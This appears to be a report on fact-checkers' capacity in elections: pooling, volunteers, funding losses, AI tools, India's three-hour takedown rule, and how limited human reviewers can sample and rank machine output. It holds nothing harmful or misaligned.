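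Pooling mainly avoids duplicate research. On Indonesia's voting day in 2024, CekFakta's members published 107 articles on 56 hoaxes. If every article had needed its own four-hour check, the work would have taken 428 hours. If each later newsroom to cover a hoax reuses the research and spends only an hour writing its own article, the total falls to 275 hours. Republishing the first article unchanged would bring it down to 224, about half. But members have to know at once who has taken an item, because two newsrooms that both start on a clip at nine and compare notes at noon will have duplicated three hours of work.

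Newsrooms that lack an audio expert do not gain one by working together. Fifty of them can send an outside expert one request instead of fifty, but she still has to examine every distinct recording they cannot settle themselves. British fact-checkers used expert analysis in about one AI case in six. At that rate, a pool checking 100 items a day would need an expert about every third day if 2% of the items involved AI, as at Shakti in 2024, and three or four times a day if 20% did, as at BOOM in 2025. The British rate may be low because experts are hard to find.

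Fact-checking networks seem to be looking for help outside journalism. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 65% of organisations worked with universities or research institutes in 2025, up from 56.7% a year earlier. Sharing findings can also spread mistakes. If one newsroom wrongly calls a genuine recording fake, its partners may publish the error in several languages before anyone notices.

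### What volunteers can do

Mafindo grew out of a Facebook group that had been debunking hoaxes since 2015. In an application that the International Fact-Checking Network (2024) approved, it reported 12 full-time staff, more than 1,000 local volunteers and about 95,000 online volunteers in August 2023. The online community checks hoaxes together, which helps the professional fact-checkers. A fact-checking committee has editorial control over what Mafindo publishes.

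Volunteers are most useful for steps whose results an editor can confirm quickly. If a volunteer finds the original of a cropped video, the editor can see within a minute whether the footage matches. A local volunteer can visit the place where a video was supposedly filmed, or ask the nearest election office about it, as a reporter did in the North Sumatra case. Volunteers can also translate, transcribe and group copies of the same clip. They are less useful for judging whether a voice is cloned, because an editor would have to repeat the test to check the answer. Staff should also call the people in a recording and decide the verdict.

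If volunteers do the hour of searching in a four-hour check and an editor spends 15 minutes reviewing what they find, the check takes 3.25 hours of staff time, so the same staff can complete 23% more checks.

A large following also increases the workload. Mafindo told the International Fact-Checking Network that it did not encourage people to send in claims because it was already "drowning in these requests". It still found the requests useful because they kept staff up to date without much monitoring of social media. If one in a thousand of its online volunteers sent one item a day, and each item took five minutes to read, reading the 95 items would take one of the 12 staff a full working day.

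Some volunteers will be party supporters. Mafindo includes its non-partisanship policy in its Facebook group rules, but a rule can't stop supporters of one candidate from reporting only the hoaxes that hurt that candidate. An editor can detect this by counting the tips about each candidate, and correct for it by searching more actively for hoaxes about those with fewer tips.

Recruiting volunteers also takes time. Mafindo had spent almost eight years building its community when it reported those numbers, so a network that starts a month before a vote will probably recruit a few dozen people, all of whom will need training.

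### Paying for more checkers

Hiring is the most direct way to raise throughput, but many fact-checkers have been losing money and staff. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 74.5% of organisations had budgets under $500,000 in 2025, 45.3% reported a fall in revenue, and only 22.6% described their finances as sustainable. The share adding full-time staff fell from 42.6% in 2024 to 23.4% in 2025, while the share cutting them rose from 14.9% to 38.3%.

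The number of organisations has also begun to fall. Ryan, who compiles the Duke Reporters' Lab census, counted 10 new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing, including the Irish-based Logically Facts, which had lost its revenue from Meta and TikTok.

Meta's payments made up an average of 34.3% of surveyed organisations' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Grants are now the largest source, at 46.2%, but are often short-term. More than half of the organisations (56.9%) received at least half of their income from a single source.

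In January 2025, fact-checkers learned the risk of relying on Meta for income. On the 7th, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking partnerships and introduce crowd notes, according to its Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) found that nearly 160 projects took part in Meta's programme worldwide, about a third of all active fact-checking projects. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that Meta began testing notes in March and shut the American programme three weeks later. The American partners therefore had about three months to replace the income.

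Meta still pays fact-checkers in other countries, but it is preparing to stop in much of Latin America. On 9 September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries there, but not in Brazil. During the test, the public cannot see the notes and the fact-checkers continue their work. Meta states in *Community Notes*, a policy page updated that day, that it will publish notes and move away from fact-checkers in those countries once it is confident the feature works well. It gives no date and lists no changes for other countries.

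The Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checks, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reports that the board had also advised against introducing notes in countries with high polarisation, long conflicts or a history of organised disinformation. The International Fact-Checking Network says some of the 16 countries in the Latin American test fit that description, naming Nicaragua, El Salvador, Ecuador and Venezuela.

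The American results so far suggest that notes and fact-checks cover different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% for X's system. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under the old programme, and that its system needs time to mature. That could be consistent with the low overlap, but an election editor would still want to know whether the 97% without a note included the most harmful posts.

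The midterms of November 2026 were the first national vote since Meta dropped its American fact-checking partners. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that Community Notes appeared on politicians' posts, though some notes were not fact-checks. Notes cannot appear on advertisements, so they could not correct AI-made campaign ads that ran as paid posts. They also do not reduce a post's reach, whereas Meta showed posts that its fact-checkers had labelled to fewer people.

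Losing a major funder can quickly push a network past its limit. In the earlier Indonesian example, the network could complete 15 checks a day and received 13.5 distinct claims a day. If it lost 34% of its income and the same share of its capacity, it could complete only about ten checks a day and would fall behind by about 270 claims over a 75-day campaign. Losing a funder in the spring can therefore harm an autumn election more than a sharp rise in fakes.

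### What software can speed up

Besides claim matching and reverse image search, AI tools help with other parts of a fact-check. Speech recognition turns a two-hour speech into text, so a reporter can search it for a disputed sentence. A language model can draft an article from a reporter's notes or translate the finished one.

Fact-checkers have adopted AI tools quickly. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had made them part of their routine work in 2025, and 5.1% used none, down from 20% the year before. Research was the most common use (77.4%), followed by translation (55.5%), while 30.7% used AI for writing or editing.

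Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild*, automated the search for evidence on 5,704 X posts with pictures. A model that reads text and images rewrites each post as a clear claim, lists the names, visible text and circumstances, and writes search queries from them. Software sends the queries and the picture to Google, and a second model copies the relevant passages from the articles in the results. One post claimed to show a Muslim congresswoman at an al-Qaeda training camp. The search found that the picture dated from 1978 and that she was born in 1982.

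The search found no relevant evidence for 919 of the posts (16%). Each had a Community Note citing a source its writer considered trustworthy, so someone had found evidence by hand. Some of that evidence may have been on social media, which the search left out. Of the articles it collected, 49.9% had appeared after the post, and a reporter who gets a clip within an hour of its posting would not have those. The search would therefore help least with a new fake just before a vote. Papadopoulos and colleagues also excluded edited and AI-generated pictures, so the results mainly apply to miscaptioned media.

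Few figures exist on how much time these tools save. The survey counted the organisations that use each kind of tool, and Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how well software judged claims, but neither measured reporters' time. A network could measure the saving by recording the minutes spent on each step for two weeks before and two weeks after it adopts a tool.

In the survey, 54% of fact-checkers named ethical or editorial concerns as a barrier to using AI, 48.9% named high costs and 44.5% named a lack of reliable tools. Another barrier, named by 36.5%, was poor support for languages other than English, which matters most to the networks with the fewest reporters to spare. Warren and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers about automated tools and found that they wanted to follow the software's reasoning, see the exact evidence it used and know where that evidence was uncertain or missing.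 A verdict without this information saves little time, because a reporter has to redo the work before publishing it.

Sorrentino and colleagues describe newsrooms' adoption of AI as mostly top-down and driven by vendors, with journalists little involved in the design. If a vendor raises its price or withdraws a tool in October, a small newsroom has no time to build a replacement before a November vote.

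### How the bottleneck moves

Suppose AI makes searching and writing ten times faster. Each step takes six minutes instead of an hour, but testing still takes an hour, and so do judgement and calls. The check therefore takes 2.2 hours instead of 4, and throughput rises 1.8 times, not tenfold. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that the software helps with, and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. In the example, *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 10, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8.

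| Searching and writing become | Hours per check | Throughput rises |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 3.0 | 1.3 times |
| 5 times faster | 2.4 | 1.7 times |
| 10 times faster | 2.2 | 1.8 times |
| 100 times faster | 2.02 | 2.0 times |

A network gets most of the benefit from fairly ordinary tools. Once searching and writing are ten times faster, making them ten times faster again would save 11 minutes per check, while halving the time for testing would save 30. Additional money should therefore go to testing, perhaps to pay a forensic laboratory for a guaranteed reply within a few hours.

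The 1.8 figure also depends on every reporter being able to do every step. Suppose a team of four has one person for each step, each works eight hours a day, and the team finishes eight checks a day. With the new tools, the searcher and the writer could each handle 80, but the team would still finish eight because the other two are no faster. Output rises to 14 or 15 only if the searcher and the writer learn to do testing and make calls. A newsroom that buys the software without retraining anyone may get longer queues without completing more checks.

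Editors also need time to review what the software produces. If an editor spends 15 minutes checking the search results and another 15 comparing the draft with the evidence, the full check takes 2.7 hours and throughput rises by a factor of 1.5. The review is worth the time, because an invented quotation in a fact-check would give a candidate good reason to dismiss the whole article.

The gain is smaller for the items that worry editors most. A disputed recording of a private conversation might need an hour of searching, eight of testing, two of judgement and calls, and one of writing. The same tools would cut these 12 hours to 10.2, raising throughput by 18%.

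Even a 1.8-fold increase in capacity is a large improvement for a network close to its limit. In the Indonesian example, raising capacity from 15 checks a day to 27 would cut the average time to a finding from 16 hours to under two. Real checks would speed up less, because reporters would still have to wait for replies.

### Permanent teams and election teams

A year's salary pays for one permanent checker for a year or four temporary ones for a three-month campaign. Suppose the temporary checkers work at half speed in their first month. Over the campaign, the four together do ten months of an experienced checker's work, while the permanent checker does three. If training each newcomer takes a week of an experienced colleague's time, that uses up about one of the ten months. For a load that triples before a vote, temporary staff are much better value.

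This calculation only works if experienced colleagues can train the newcomers and edit their drafts. The election projects that worked in 2024 mostly drew on existing organisations. Shakti's members were working newsrooms, and an established alliance of fact-checkers ran the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which opened less than a month before voting began. Mafindo formed a taskforce for the 2024 election from its own staff and volunteers.

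Permanent staff also develop an archive for claim matching, agreements with forensic experts, and contacts in election offices who will answer calls at weekends, none of which a team can put together in a month. They have useful work between elections too, because scams and health rumours continue. A network that cuts its permanent staff after losing a platform's funding will therefore be less able to use temporary staff later.

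Temporary staff can bring local knowledge that the core team lacks, but they need preparation. Global Voices reports that many Indonesian fact-checkers are freelancers from other kinds of reporting who may have had limited training. Courses designed in the capital often overlook the social, ethnic and political pressures that local journalists face. A reporter in a small town may have to call an official she depends on for other stories, and a remote editor could make that call for her.

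Most networks can probably afford a small permanent team to handle editing, forensic contacts and the archive, with partner newsrooms and temporary reporters doing most of the searching and local calls. Everyone should practise together on an invented recording a month or two before the vote, while there is still time to change who approves what. Temporary contracts should run until the official result, because hoaxes about the count can continue for weeks after the vote, as they did in Indonesia.

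## Deciding what humans should review when they cannot review everything

Fact-checkers, software companies reviewing AI-written code, and platforms reviewing posts that their own software removes all face more machine output than they can examine. The usual worry about human oversight in these settings is that output grows faster than the number of reviewers, so reviewers with deadlines must cover less of it, take less care over each item, or finish late.

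The argument rests on simple accounting:

items × share reviewed × minutes per review = reviewers × minutes each can work before the deadline

If the number of items doubles and the total time available for review stays the same, reviewers must check a smaller share of the items or spend less time on each one. A later deadline gives them more time, but this only helps with a temporary surge.

Elections give mixed support to the first step. The flood of deepfakes forecast for 2024 did not arrive, but BOOM's AI-related checks doubled in 2025, which made the step look sounder. The second step clearly holds for elections because fact-checkers cannot move the date of a vote, but in other settings managers often choose the deadline.

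The third step assumes without justification that each review takes as long as before and that nobody can reduce the number of items. Software can shorten some reviews, but if testing still takes an hour, the time saved is less than the software's speed suggests. The argument also doesn't show that less review does any harm, because some of the skipped reviews might have found nothing.

### A company that doubled its output

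*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they join the product. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

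| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Review coverage fell, and judging by their comments, reviewers also took less care. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Review also became slower, with AI-written changes taking about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

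People did more reviewing in total. If the shares in the table apply to the same months as the growth in volume, the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had found little, or the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. Either explanation weakens the claim that less human review must mean worse results.

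There is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but only weak evidence against slow damage. He et al. point out that reversals miss many defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. A developer reverses a change only after someone notices a problem, and with fewer people reading the code, that may take longer. Reversals per developer rose by 1.4 times, but other changes grew faster. The company was also unusually well placed, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

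Public code shows a smaller shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, using code review as a rough measure of human attention. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that rate held steady. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", people who direct many coding agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of their gap comes from who they are and how they work.

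### How reviewers fail under load

People who rarely see fakes become worse at spotting them. In the identity-check experiments in *You shall not pass*, participants judged whether faces matched. Mismatches made up 20% of cases for some participants and 80% for others, and later experiments used 10% and 90%. Participants made more errors on whichever type of case, match or mismatch, was rarer. People probably miss more fakes in real checks, since perhaps fewer than 1% of travellers present a fake ID. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare, so experience does not solve the problem.

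A simple model helps explain why. Suppose a reviewer rates how suspicious each file seems, and her ratings for fakes average two standard deviations above those for genuine files. She labels a file fake if its rating is above a cutoff, which she sets to make the fewest total mistakes.

| Share of files that are fake | Fakes she misses | Genuine files she calls fake |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 38% |
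| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 38% | 5% |
| 1% | 90% | Under 0.1% |

The reviewer's ability to tell fakes from genuine files is the same in every row. When 1% of files are fake, she is right 99% of the time but misses nine fakes in ten. Real people may not shift this far, but the experiments found a shift in the same direction. If, at the same 1% rate, she instead treats a missed fake as 20 times worse than a false alarm, she misses 42% of the fakes and wrongly flags 3.6% of the genuine files.

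The top row applies to specialist deepfake tiplines, where most files may well be fake, so staff are more likely to reject a genuine recording. A network can test for both this error and the opposite one, accepting a fake, by slipping files with known answers into the queue and counting how many its reviewers get wrong.

Sorrentino and colleagues cite research showing that people rely too much on a system's recommendations and find it hard to override wrong ones, even when the recommendations come with explanations. Suppose a detector and a reviewer each miss 30% of fakes, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then 9% of fakes get past both. If the reviewer accepts half of the detector's all-clears without looking, about 20% get through, and if she accepts all of them, 30% do. Recording her own judgement before she sees the detector's score would keep the two checks separate, but she would have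 to look at every file.

A reviewer's unaided eye is not a very reliable way to spot deepfakes. *Is this real?*, a 2026 comparison of people and machines, summarises earlier experiments. With still faces, people did no better than chance in some studies and were right 60% to 65% of the time in others, and they were often overconfident. With video, accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%.

Software developers seem aware that AI reviewers can be wrong. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% reported checking whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. However, 79% also used AI to understand the code or guide their review, so they may be checking those comments with knowledge they got from a similar model. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many errors the developers caught.

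Fatigue is an obvious possible explanation for the extra silent approvals at the company He and colleagues studied, but it is hard to isolate. The approvals could also have come from reviewers who trusted the AI review or who correctly passed simple changes. A newsroom could test for fatigue by planting equally difficult known fakes early and late in a shift and comparing how many its staff catch.

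### India's three-hour rule

On 10 February 2026 India's IT ministry cut the deadline for platforms to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three after an official or court order. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* reports that the limit for complaints in sensitive cases, such as nudity or impersonation, fell from 24 hours to two. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post.

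The government presented the change as a response to deepfakes and other synthetic media. According to Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability*, officials said they had heard complaints that platforms acted too slowly to limit the spread of harmful content. The complaint has some basis, because at the six-hour half-life assumed for the Weil clip, a platform that takes 36 hours to act prevents only about 2% of the views still to come when the order arrives, while one that takes three hours prevents 71%.

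The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, immediately objected that the new time limits "eliminate any meaningful human review" and would push platforms towards automatic removal. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026) reproduces its statement. Supreme Court Observer's *Tick tock takedown* adds that satire, political speech and posts in regional languages need interpretation. A platform that might lose its legal protection has good reason to remove such posts before assessing them.

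The main difficulty for a large platform is the three-hour limit rather than the number of orders. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that agencies sent about 298,000 web addresses to platforms from March to July 2026, or nearly 2,000 a day. At 15 minutes each, about 60 reviewers working eight hours a day could read them all. Three hours is enough to notice that a post is a birthday greeting, but not to establish whether a disputed recording is genuine, which took AFP about six hours for the Slovak clip.

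The shorter limit leaves little time for the platform's review, which served as a second opinion on the official's order. Supporters of the rule could reply that the official has already exercised judgement, but that official may be a police officer whose superiors answer to the politicians in the post.

The February rules also require large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove "exactly identical" copies of content that authorities have ordered removed. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of identical copies, not to more orders. If the software removes only identical copies, one careful human decision can properly cover thousands of them.

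The youth wing of the opposition Congress party says the software removes much more. Its lawsuit against Meta and the government lists a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute, which it says had only the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi, in common. The software may be matching a picture and ignoring the rest of the post. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) has gone to court over two of its own reels about Supreme Court proceedings. Meta has reinstated some posts and calls the system an unprecedented technical effort that it is still refining.

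The rule requires "appropriate human oversight" of the automated tools and periodic review of their accuracy and bias. Spending one minute reviewing each of about 30,000 daily restrictions would take 500 hours of work a day. Meta could afford that, but a minute is hardly enough to judge political speech in a dozen languages. The known mistakes cannot be used to estimate how often the software errs, because they were reported by people with lawyers or an audience.

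### Five ways to use limited attention

An example with invented numbers helps to compare the main designs. Suppose 1,000 items arrive each day, 20 of them harmful. Reviewers have time for 100 careful reviews, each with a 90% chance of recognising a harmful item. Software ranks the items by risk, and its top 100 include 12 of the harmful ones.

| Design | Harmful items stopped, of 20 | Main cost |
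|---|---|---|
| Review everything in a tenth of the time | 6, if a hurried review catches 30% | Reviewers approve most items without thinking |
| Review the 100 riskiest | 11 | Eight harmful items never reach a person |
| Review 100 at random | 2 | Most of the harm continues |
| Let software remove the 100 riskiest and hear appeals | 12 | 88 harmless items disappear, some for good |
| Close the source of half the harmful items | 10 | Everything else from that source disappears too |

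Requiring people to review everything can produce the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted. The requirement still makes sense when there are few items and a mistake would be serious, as with a police order against a candidate's speech in the last week of a campaign.

Reviewing by risk does better in the example, and election editors already work this way. Software developers are starting to do the same. In *Level Up!*, 25% used AI to decide which parts of a change deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to track which code people no longer read. A ranking will miss harmful items that the ranker can't recognize, so an editor also needs to review some items regardless of their rank. In the example, moving 20 of the 100 reviews to randomly chosen items would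 let through at most about two more harmful items a day.

Letting software act first stops every harmful item in the ranking within seconds and leaves people to review only disputed cases. It suits spam and exact copies of known fakes. For political speech, it depends on whether people can appeal in time, and the Indian cases are discouraging. According to the Congress lawsuit, Meta's notices cited no court order or government direction, so users had nothing specific to contest. *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) reports that a freedom-of-information request about notices sent through the government's takedown portal went unanswered. Only one police station replied to similar questions put to the Delhi police. A successful appeal may also come too late. A harmless post restored after 36 hours has lost the same share of its audience that a fake would reach if a platform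 took 36 hours to remove it.

Acting upstream means dealing with accounts and generators instead of single items, and it works best when a few sources produce much of the harm. In the Assam campaign, one Instagram account had 88% of the views of the AI-generated posts that researchers found, and ElevenLabs could ban people who misused its voices. India's February rules also require labels and origin data on synthetic material, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains. None of these measures address an old video with a false caption. A mistake also does more harm upstream. Sinha reports that Instagram restricted the whole account of the cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October 2026, which suppressed all his work at once.

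### What 300 random items can show

A random sample is the best way to find out how much the other designs miss. If 1% of items are bad, the chance that 300 randomly chosen items are all fine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one bad item. This chance is almost the same whether the pool has 30,000 items or five million.

| Share of items that are bad | Chance that 300 random items include at least one |
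|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 26% |

If reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 items, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To be as confident that it is below about 0.1%, they would need to find nothing wrong in about 3,000 items.

Reviewing a sample of decisions can estimate how many are wrong, but it directly corrects only the mistakes in the sample. If 1% of Meta's 5.44 million restrictions in India were mistakes, a sample of 300 would contain about three, and Meta could restore those posts. About 54,000 others would stay blocked until Meta corrected the software, which the sample would give it reason to do.

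The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad item they see. If they miss four in ten, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 84%. The rarity effect is also strongest in a random sample, because nearly everything in it is fine. Reviewers' miss rate on planted test items would show how much to correct the estimate.

Where platforms publish view counts, reviewers can sample items in proportion to their views, so that widely seen fakes are more likely to be checked. Sampling each language separately would prevent results from widely used languages from masking errors in less common ones.

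Sampling can reduce harm if finding a bad item has consequences for its source. Suppose a platform checks a random 1% of posts and investigates any account behind a fake. An account that posts 100 fakes has a 63% chance of being caught, but one that posts a single fake before a vote has a 1% chance.

### Which lessons carry over from elections

People who make election fakes want them to escape notice and may learn which subjects a risk ranking neglects. The developers and tools at the company He and colleagues studied were presumably trying to produce working software, so its steady reversal rate is little evidence of how well review would work against someone trying to do damage. Random checks still work well in elections because nobody can predict which items reviewers will choose. Even without an opponent, an AI model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of outputs, and an AI reviewer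 trained on similar data may miss it, much as different detectors miss the same fakes.

Independent evidence is also valuable when people review work done by AI. A reporter can settle a dispute over a recording by finding the original, the place or a witness. Similarly, a code reviewer can run the program and its tests, and a scientist reviewing automated research can repeat an experiment. These checks don't depend on the reviewer's impression or on the machine's account of its own work. They are scarcest in the kinds of cases that are also hard for an election desk, such as a private conversation that only one person recorded. An organisation that delegates work to AI often has more evidence to check, because it can require logs, sources and tests from the start.

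The biggest difference between reviewing code and verifying election media is how easily mistakes can be undone. A company can reverse a bad code change, often within minutes, so it can let some changes through and watch what happens. Voters cannot take back a vote after learning that a clip was fake, and restoring a blocked post does not bring back its audience. Some AI output is as easy to undo as code, but a sent payment or a published personal address is not. It is therefore reasonable to review only a sample of reversible work and have a person check each irreversible step before it happens, even when it looks routine.

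The deadline matters as much as the number of reviewers. Fact-checkers cannot postpone a vote or limit how many fake clips anonymous people make. A software company can delay a release or limit how many changes its AI agents submit until reviewers catch up, an option the three-step argument leaves out. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output. In India the government sets the time limit and its agencies issue many of the orders, so extending the limit could give reviewers more time to question the government's own orders. The Congress party's youth wing has asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the automated-removal rule before state elections in early 2027. Sinha reports that Meta opposed the request on 3 December and that the court adjourned the case to 18 January.
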